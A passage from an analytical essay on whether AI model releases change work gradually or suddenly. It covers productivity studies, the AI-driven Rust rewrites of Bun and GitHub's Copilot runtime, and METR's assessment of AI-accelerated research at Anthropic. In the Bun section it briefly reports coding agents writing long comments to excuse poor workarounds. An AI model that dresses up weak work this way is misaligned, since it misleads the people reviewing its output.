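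Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing active engineers who used either agent in the first full week of January with engineers who never used one. They used 15 months of earlier data on how the two groups' output moved together to predict what the first group would have produced without the agents. The first group merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

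The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The team contrasts this with an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, where the gain had vanished by the third month. The newer gain may have lasted because the agents of 2026 are better than the tools of 2024–25, as the threshold view would predict. Alternatively, the Cursor study averaged over whole projects, so its gain could have shrunk as less enthusiastic developers joined in.

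The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and the keenest might have become more productive anyway. The team repeated the analysis with a false start date of 6 October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to +8.6%). That makes it less likely that the keenest engineers were already on a different trend, but something else could still have changed for them in January. All three researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

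Individual engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one. They merged 50% more when they used one on five or more days. These figures are weaker evidence because a week full of meetings leaves less time both for using agents and for writing code.

Engineers took up the agents at different times. Their odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager had recently used it. This could partly be because similar people work together, but it is also what one would expect on the gradual view if people learn new tools from one another. Company policy mattered too, as shortly after the study period Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move them to Copilot CLI.

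### Bun's 11-day rewrite

Pull request counts measure only the work that people chose to do. Agents might change practice more by making new kinds of project worthwhile, such as rewriting a large program in another language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites the programmer Joel Spolsky's warning in 2000 that a rewrite from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, then lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, GitHub and Bun.

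Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mainly in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler catches many such errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines in Rust. Work on bug fixes and new features would have had to stop in the meantime, so he would never have done it.

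In May 2026 he tried it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, though he did not expect to succeed. The model did much of the work. He had early access to it because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is that of an Anthropic employee.

He first spent three hours with Claude discussing how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were overwriting one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible and divided the agents between four copies of the project. About 64 agents were running at the peak. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections.

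According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days, but none of it compiled, so most of the 11 days went into fixing it. Once the full set of tests could run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms.

He spent most of this time reading the agents' output, comparing much of the new code with the old, and changing the agents' instructions whenever he saw a recurring fault. For instance, when agents wrote long comments to excuse poor workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject them.

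The tests still missed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed, but the new version fixes 128 bugs. In one test of 2,000 consecutive builds, it used 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison found traces of the Rust version in his own copy.

Sumner had divided the job into thousands of short tasks, such as translating a file or repairing a failed test, so this result does not show a time horizon of three working years. The old code specified what each piece should do. Over a million automatic checks, which did not have to be translated themselves, showed whether the whole program still worked. The briefing and checking terms in the earlier cost formula were therefore unusually small for a project of this size.

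Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months. The target came from a Microsoft job advertisement, which gave the figures as one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. Sumner beat those numbers, but on a well-tested program that he had largely written himself. Few old systems are like that, so his result is little guide for a bank whose old code has few tests and was written by people who have left.

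### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Coding agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines for roughly $120,000 in tokens.

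GitHub promoted the Rust rewrite of its Copilot runtime as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, since Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the code that connects the new software to other programs. No person read all of the Rust code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team delivered the rewrite in 128 pull requests. These averaged over 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer can check line by line, so the team also relied on automated tests.

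GitHub's project took about nine times as long as Bun's. Sumner replaced everything at once, whereas GitHub moved one part at a time and kept releasing new versions throughout. The method probably explains more of the difference than the choice of model does.

It also makes the project hard to link to a release. Copilot users can choose between models, including those of other companies, and about a dozen flagship models would come out in 14.5 weeks at the rate Segreto counted for early 2026. Bun's rewrite is easier to link to a single model, because Sumner began it to find out whether a new model could do it.

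### How much was the model?

Even for Bun, nobody has published the same attempt with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.8, so it is unclear whether the rewrite needed Fable 5. Sumner also credits a new Claude Code feature called dynamic workflows, which kept the 64 agents running. He says he would otherwise have had to build his own system.

The Microsoft engineers who never used a command-line agent still had Copilot in their editors, and threddyrex's port shows that this version of Copilot could run Opus 4.5. If Microsoft's engineers had the same choice of models, much of the 24% gain probably came from using a different kind of tool. Hua's interval for the effect of upgrading the model in Claude Code has an upper limit of a 10.2% rise in merged pull requests, which is below the lower limit of Microsoft's interval. The two studies cover different people and periods, but starting to use an agent appears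 to have a larger effect than getting a better model for it.

Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more pull requests in the weeks they used it, while those who used only Claude Code merged 11% more. Different divisions had access to each agent, so the difference does not show which is better, but it is another reason not to attribute the gain to models alone.

Sumner works for the company that sells the model, so price mattered less to him than it would to most firms. He puts the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000. At Fable 5's prices, about $72,000 of that was for text that agents had already processed and read again from the cache. The same number of tokens would cost about $89,000 at the prices Anthropic set for Fable 5.2 six months later. A firm that could justify spending $89,000 on a rewrite, but not $165,000, could therefore go ahead after the price cuts even if the new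 model were no more capable.

Learning how to prepare the work may have been as important as any of these. When the .NET team first tried the Copilot agent in May 2025, the team had not told it how to build the software, and a firewall stopped it from downloading what it needed. The success rate was 38% before the team began to fix these problems and 69% afterwards. Microsoft's account attributes the improvement to preparation instead of better models. This is an overstatement, because the 69% covers all the months up to March 2026, including those with newer models. Still, the rate had already reached 69% in June and July 2025, although that figure is based on only 36 pull requests.

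Haim Ari, an engineer at Start.io, had a similar experience when he handed the rewrite of a large Java system to a coding agent. He had the agent analyse the old code, wrote a plan with explicit criteria for completion, and taught the agent how to work in his repository before letting it run alone. He says that skipping any of these steps would have meant endless manual intervention.

Agents also create work that a better model does not remove. On a flight in January 2026, the .NET engineer started nine pull requests from a phone, which left colleagues with an estimated five to nine hours of reviewing. A week later, three were still open, partly because nobody had got round to them. The engineer could start handing work to agents in an afternoon, but the team needed longer to work out how to review it all.

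## Experiments that compare many models on the same work

An engineer who starts using a new model often gets a new tool and takes on different tasks at the same time, so the model's effect is hard to isolate in GitHub records. Experiments can isolate it more easily by keeping the task fixed and changing only the model. Two research programmes have done this, with dozens of models between them. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, times people as they work with different models. The research group MIT FutureTech asks experienced workers to rate what the models produce on their own.

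### Translators with 13 different models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) studied 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 randomly assigned language models. The texts took about ten minutes each and included business, academic and literary writing. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned the participant a $2 bonus.

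Access to any of the models cut the average time from 601 seconds to 414. Merali compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised grades by a quarter of a point, or 0.18 standard deviations. Translators who were slow on the first text gained more speed (21.1%) than those who were fast (4.9%).

The gain from using a weak model instead of no AI was much larger than the later gains from moving to stronger models. On Merali's fitted line, a model trained with a few hundred times less compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the study, would provide 55% of Sonnet's benefit. Training it with ten times the compute would raise that to 73%.

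### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, extended the design to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each again worked with one of 13 models or with none. The nine tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager used two long International Monetary Fund reports to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least five out of seven.

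Merali found that task time fell by 8% for each year of model progress, measured by the models' release dates. The standard error gives an interval from about 0.5% to 15%. About a third of the observations come from people who had no AI. Merali treated them as if they had used a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% is the benefit of having any model at all.

The comparison among AI users alone is much less certain. Ten times the compute was associated with 6% less time, but the interval runs from 16% less to 6% more, so better models may have made no difference to speed. Merali also attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but that split depends on the same uncertain estimate.

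Merali's results are only weak evidence that gains were slower on tasks that needed other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Time on these tasks fell by 4.8% a year, which was not statistically significant, compared with 10.7% on analysis and writing tasks. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, abilities and experience with AI, the yearly gains were almost the same, at 9.6% and 10.5%. There is stronger evidence that having any AI helped less on the tasks that needed other software. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on those tasks and by $1.58 a minute on the others.

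Merali also had experts grade the quality of the models' unedited answers on tasks that needed no other software. Each tenfold increase in compute raised these grades by about half a point, and the best models averaged over six out of seven. People working alone averaged 3.5, while people working with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had.

Participants therefore improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger models' answers worse. They would probably have earned the bonus more often by submitting the best models' first answers unchanged. Merali suggests that people edit the work towards their own standard, but the experiment was not designed to explain why. It also had only 109 unedited answers from 11 models, and the translators' grades rose with better models, so the pattern does not hold in general.

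If this holds for much office work, several years of model improvement could go unused as long as people treat the models as writing partners. Someone who then began to hand over whole tasks would get most of that improvement at once, so their work would change abruptly at a time that had little to do with the latest release.

### What 8% a year means for one release

If task time falls 8% a year, a model released four months after the last one would cut it by 2.7%, since 0.92 to the power of one third is 0.973. On a 26-minute task, that is 43 seconds. With a new model every 29 days, Anthropic's pace in early 2026, each release would save about ten seconds. At 15% a year, the top of the interval, four months of progress would save only 5%.

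The translators' results give a similar figure. Training compute grew about sixfold a year in Merali's second sample, so it would nearly double in four months. A translator using the newer model would finish about 3% sooner, saving 14 seconds on a text that takes seven minutes to translate.

No firm would notice this in its ordinary records, because task times vary too much. The standard errors in Merali's second experiment imply a standard deviation of about 20 minutes around the 26-minute average. A firm would therefore have to time about 13,000 tasks before the release and another 13,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7% change. A department of 50 people who each did ten such tasks a week would need six months of records on either side of the release, and by then it would have a newer model. Comparing each person with their own earlier work would reduce the number of tasks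 needed, but probably still leave it in the thousands.

The same rate would reduce task time by 22% over three years, which would matter a great deal to a firm. The gradual view predicts this pattern, in which no release stands out but the total gain is substantial. But Merali's method could hardly have found any other pattern, because it fits a smooth curve through all the models and the second experiment has only about 24 observations per model among AI users. If one of the 13 models had been far more useful than the one before it, the analysis would have spread that jump across the whole period.

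### Old models and set tasks

The age of the models is a serious limit. Merali's second paper came out in December 2025, a month after Claude Opus 4.5, so it covers few if any of the models that Willison and Karpathy credit with making coding agents work. Participants also used the models through a text chat window, with little or no access to tools, so when a task called for a spreadsheet, the person had to build it. The slow progress on those tasks is weak evidence of how an agent that can open the spreadsheet itself would perform.

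The set tasks matter at least as much. Everyone in a group did the same half-hour job whichever model they had, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out one of the main ways a better model could change practice, by leading people to attempt work they otherwise wouldn't. Sumner would never have rewritten Bun by hand, so no experiment that timed people on their usual tasks would have counted the rewrite as a gain.

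Set tasks can also make AI look more useful than it is in a firm. The economist Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that such studies mostly use narrow, well-defined tasks, prompt people to use AI and often train them. Employees have to work out for themselves where AI helps, and only 36% felt properly trained in a survey by the consulting firm BCG. So the 8% estimates what a year of progress does for people doing a short assignment with a chatbot, and the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

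### A crashing wave or a rising tide?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT FutureTech study, tests the shape of progress more directly. The team revised it in July 2026 with far more data. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which they expected a language model to save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each up to about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do it.

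The team gave each example to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each model wrote one answer of at most 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated all five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer with no edits, and the team counted that as success. The rater also estimated how long the task would take a person. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

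The test is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If models nearly always succeed on tasks below some length and nearly always fail above it, a better model will suddenly become able to do a whole band of tasks just beyond the old limit. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If success is only slightly lower on long tasks than on short ones, a better model will do a little better at every length, which they call a rising tide. They fit the curve

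ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

where p is the chance of success and T is the task's length in human working time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α sets the overall level, and β is the slope. METR's curve has the same form, so the two slopes are comparable.

The slope was −0.27, so a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length will succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same curve to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, which would lower success from 60% to 34%. This comparison understates the contrast because the fit to METR's data pools strong and weak models. For a single model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the ratio used in earlier sections, METR's curve has a slope of about −2, and success drops from 60% to 17%.

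Models from 2025 beat those from 2023–24 by almost the same amount at every task length, which is a more direct sign of a rising tide. But larger models had a bigger advantage over smaller ones on short tasks than on long ones.

The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030, or 78% to 91% if the answer has to be better than an average worker's. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. That label is questionable, because they fitted the trend to models released by August 2025, and METR's measurements of later models show progress speeding up, at least in software.

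The shape of the curve is more certain than the success rates. In the first version, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues had about 17,000 ratings and estimated a 50% success rate on three- to four-hour tasks in mid-2024. The July figures imply about 57% for the same tasks and period. The overall slope barely changed, from −0.31 to −0.27. Some groups of occupations had slopes as steep as −0.93 in the March data, but with more ratings the steepest was −0.39, so the apparent waves were probably mostly noise.

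### How sudden is a wave?

A steep curve produces sudden change only if it also moves quickly. The rate that matters to a worker is how fast success rises on tasks of the length they do, which depends on both the slope and the pace of progress. The table gives this rate for the MIT trend among the best models, and for METR's curve at its older and more recent doubling times.

| Curve | Success on tasks ten times as long, starting from 60% | Gain from four months' progress, starting from 50% | Time to go from 10% to 90% success at one length |
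|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | 52% | 3 points | 11 years |
| METR, doubling every 7 months | 17% | 8 points | 4.3 years |
| METR, doubling every 3.6 months | 17% | 16 points | 2.2 years |

Even the fastest wave in the table takes over two years to pass. At its early-2026 pace, Anthropic alone would release about 28 models in that time. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* also describes a wave as AI going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. The dispute between waves and tides is therefore about whether workers get a couple of years' warning or a decade's. A typical release doesn't take an average task from failure to success on either curve.

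The table also explains why Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6. Their curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so a tiny rise in success greatly increases the matching task length. One doubling of task length corresponds to a rise of only about two percentage points in the success rate in the MIT data, but to a rise from 50% to 64% on METR's curve. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, and doubling times from the two studies should not be compared.

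### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is probably the main reason. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite right answer, and many consist of steps that depend on one another. Success will fall steeply with length if longer tasks involve many more linked steps, but slowly if they mainly require more reading or more careful wording.

The difference between software and other work cannot be the whole explanation, because the curve is also shallow for computing and mathematical occupations in the MIT data, with a slope of −0.29. How each study tests the models probably matters as much as the field.

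METR's agents take many actions, and the results of earlier actions affect later ones. An agent that installs the wrong version of a program in the first hour may spend the next five dealing with the resulting errors. The models in the MIT study wrote one short answer from a complete brief. They did not have to do some of the things that make long tasks hard, such as finding a missing file, asking a colleague what a client meant or recovering from their own mistakes.

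This also casts doubt on the task lengths. Half of the examples are estimated to take a person more than two hours and 45 minutes, and a tenth more than 25 hours. Yet each has a brief of about 150 words and an answer of at most 700. Raters may have been thinking of the whole task, including meetings and research whose results the model was given in the brief. If so, many of the "long" tasks were not much longer for the model than the short ones, and the curve would look flat whatever the models' abilities.

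Mertens and colleagues tested for errors in the estimated times. They calculate that random errors would typically have to be as large as a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs, which they consider implausible. This is a good answer to the worry that people guess badly, but a weaker one if the raters consistently timed a different task from the one the model did.

The standard of success differs too. METR's programs check whether the result works, so a single fault can cause six hours of otherwise good work to be marked as a failure. A rater deciding whether a manager would accept a memo may forgive a weak paragraph or miss a wrong figure. Rating errors also flatten the curve. If raters rejected one in five acceptable answers and accepted one in five unacceptable ones, a true fall in the success rate from 90% to 30% would look like a fall from 74% to 38%.

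The raters' standard does not seem to have separated good models from bad ones very well. On a task of median length, the fitted curves give 64% success for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 56% for smaller ones. The smaller group includes capable models such as GPT-5 mini, but also Llama 2 7B and the tiny Gemma 3 1B. A gap of only eight points suggests that raters were easy to satisfy on many answers. If so, the study would understate how much better the newer models are at harder work.

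Success also falls slowly over some task lengths in METR's data. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of tasks under four minutes and 94% of those between 16 minutes and about an hour, with a sharp drop only on much longer tasks. On the MIT trend, the best models of mid-2024 succeeded on 67% of tasks that take a person about six minutes and 44% of those that take about five days, so a worker could reasonably try a model on tasks of any length but always had to check its work.

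Real use offers a third measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes Anthropic's analysis of two million conversations and other records of Claude's use from November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 came out. Claude succeeded less often as the work became more complex, so Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains. But Claude judged the records, and people choose which tasks to give it, so this analysis cannot show which slope is right.

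The study whose conditions most resemble a manager's own work is the better guide. The MIT curve is more relevant to someone who pastes a full brief into a chatbot and uses the reply, while METR's is more relevant to a team that gives an agent access to its systems and comes back hours later. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens warning that the success rates do not mean the same share of tasks can or should be automated today, partly because workers seldom have all the information in one place.

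### Can one job still cross a threshold?

Particular jobs can change suddenly even when average progress is steady. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and each month models go from always failing to always succeeding at one of them. The average rises by one point a month, but people who do that month's task see it change overnight. If the order in which models learn to do the tasks is unrelated to task length, the curve of success against length will also be flat. The shallow slope in the MIT data is therefore evidence against waves in which length determines which tasks models can suddenly do. It provides little evidence about waves that depend on something else, such as whether a model can do reliable arithmetic or read a scanned form.

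To find those, a study would have to follow the same task through many successive models. Mertens and colleagues had only five answers to each example. They fitted separate curves for 22 groups of occupations, and these were mostly shallow or flat, but each group averages over many different tasks. The groups are also too small to show the effect of one release. Legal tasks have 600 ratings across 41 models, or about 15 per model, so the difference between two successive models has a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. For management, one of the largest groups, the margin is still about 11 points.

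Gains on individual tasks probably differ widely from the average, because time horizons vary so much between tasks, as *Where's my ten minute AGI?* also notes. Opus 4.6's large gain on four of METR's machine-learning problems is one example. Even a three-point rise in success can change what a worker does if they are close to the point where handing a task to AI starts to save time.

As in the O-ring model, the success rate on a whole project can also rise much more abruptly than the success rate on its parts. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks of an hour and a half each, and needs human repair unless all ten succeed. On the MIT trend, success on each task rises from 60% in mid-2024 to 82% at the start of 2027 and 94% at the start of 2030. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed rises from 0.6% to 13% and then 53%. For years the models would seem useless for whole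 projects, even though they were steadily improving at the individual tasks.

The economist Philip Trammell reaches a similar conclusion by looking at whole streams of work instead of single tasks. *New AI Economics Brief issue 1* summarises his argument that automation may come later but faster than people expect, and reports two results from 2025 that fit it. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching professionals on the well-specified tasks in GDPval, where graders preferred its work 47% of the time. But AI agents completed less than 2.5% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Today's agents are much stronger, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways, but a model can evidently do individual parts of a job well long before it can complete the whole job.

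Even so, the late acceleration in the ten-task example adds little per release. Before 2030, the chance of finishing the whole project rises by at most about 14 percentage points a year, or roughly five points between models released four months apart.

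## AI research inside Anthropic

The researchers in those experiments set the tasks, so participants could not reorganise their work around a better model. Anthropic can do this, its staff use new models before customers do, and it benefits greatly from faster research. If a single release can quickly change how an organisation works, it should do so there. But Anthropic also sells the models, so its figures about itself deserve more caution than most.

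### What the staff hand over

The survey of Anthropic's staff that Hua cited came out in December 2025 and had 132 respondents. Most said they could fully hand over only 0 to 20% of their work. Opus 4.5 had been out for a few weeks at most, so they were mainly describing earlier models. The bracket is also so wide that someone who went from handing over 2% of their work to 18% would have given the same answer both times.

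METR (2026) found several faults in another staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was too small, the framing and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of its AI research that AI performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff do these tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the AI's part on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4, AI does most of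 a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. None of it was fully autonomous. That is a large change in six months, but Claude did the grading, and a list of tasks from July may not match what staff were doing in February. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 all came out between February and August, so the figures cannot show whether one of them caused most of the rise.

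A share like this can also rise sharply while the underlying progress is steady. Suppose Claude's involvement across tasks follows a bell curve, and the whole curve moves towards more AI involvement at a constant pace. If one shift takes the share above level 4 from 1% to 26%, a second shift of the same size would take it to 85%. Reaching the first 1% might have taken years of similar shifts.

Anthropic had published other measures in June, in *When AI builds itself*. Tom's Hardware reports some of the results, as does The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

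| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day | 2021–24 level | 8 times as much (Q2 2026) |
| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of training code in a recurring test | about 3 times (Opus 4, May 2025) | about 52 times (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Score for choosing the next step at difficult points in research | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

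The first row describes what staff produced, while the others describe what the models could do. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

The code figures at least form a series, and Anthropic's graph of them bends upwards in 2025 and again in 2026, which suggests more than one change. But each bar covers a whole quarter, and Opus 4.5 came out halfway through one, so that bar combines work from before and after the release. The graph also marks staff access to Mythos Preview and its release separately, so working habits at Anthropic could start to change well before the release that seems to explain the change.

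### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

To judge whether its research is speeding up, Anthropic needs a measure of capability that covers several years of models. A single benchmark won't do, because early models fail nearly everything on a hard test and later ones pass nearly everything on an easy one. A capability index combines many benchmarks instead. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the version from Epoch AI uses item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. In a simple form,

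s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where s is the model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model does not have to take every test, since any reasonable subset gives an estimate of C.

For example, suppose a is 0.1 and a new model raises C from 130 to 140. The score rises from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and from 88% to 95% on one with a difficulty of 110. The same improvement adds 23 percentage points on one test and 7 on the other. This is one reason Fable 5.2's gains varied so much between the benchmarks in its launch table.

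The index corrects for this, but it treats ability as a single quantity. A model that gets much better at coding and slightly worse at writing can get the same score as one that improves a little at both. The units have no meaning outside the scale, and the score depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Anthropic's version is the AECI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The AECI is central to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that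 METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

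The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. Other methods gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, or its earlier scores too low, and either would make the later rise look steeper. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also mentions the possibility that Anthropic's models have become too closely fitted to the benchmarks. METR also warns that the models are close to the maximum score on many tests.

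The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's contribution, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is the combined effect of all the models and tools Anthropic uses, and one release has a far smaller effect.

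Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. The AECI analysis is therefore the part of the case that METR could publish, and it may not be the best part. METR's endorsement of the conclusion is some evidence for it, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

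### Is it a factor of two yet?

The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted material.

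Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lost some confidence in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered the models' improvements.

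METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The threshold is useful for deciding when to add safeguards, but a company can cross it without a marked change in how its staff work, because nobody's working day changes when the factor goes from 1.97 to 2.03.

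### One jump or a steeper slope?

The index might have risen faster because of one exceptional model. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger class of model than Opus. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

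A jump at Mythos combined with faster progress afterwards remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that this combination fits the data quite well if progress after the jump is 1.63 times as fast as before. The margins of error are large enough that dprkay also thinks the whole bend in the graph could be noise. The AECI therefore supports neither a purely gradual account nor one in which Mythos explains the entire gain.

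The timing is harder still to interpret, because a model can speed up only the development of later models. Opus 4.5's score mostly reflects how Anthropic's staff worked before they had it. If Opus 4.5 changed their habits in November 2025, the index would reflect this only after they had learned to use the model and trained another with its help. dprkay guesses that better methods for pretraining, the first stage of training, take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to the later stages. This delay also fits METR's view that the acceleration in late 2025 was partly due to something other than AI. A bend in the index in October 2025 is therefore poor evidence that work at Anthropic changed that month.

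### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the rate of progress could require much more than doubling the speed of the people doing the research. Cotra assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing at the same pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

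Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. Tripling that rate with the same compute therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling progress at first required researchers to work, in effect, four to nine times as fast, and that it now requires them to work perhaps ten times as fast, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

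The result depends heavily on the assumption about compute. The ninefold increase would be about fivefold if labour mattered twice as much as compute, and 27-fold if labour mattered half as much. Cotra notes that ten is close to the answer of about 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, but EconoTimes reports that METR gave those polls little weight because people had not thought hard about their answers. People also misjudged their own speed in METR's first developer trial, which is another reason for doubt.

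A fourfold productivity gain is much more than writing code four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it as the point where Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in merged code. Assuming each line is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption is also a strong one, because agents may write more code than needed.

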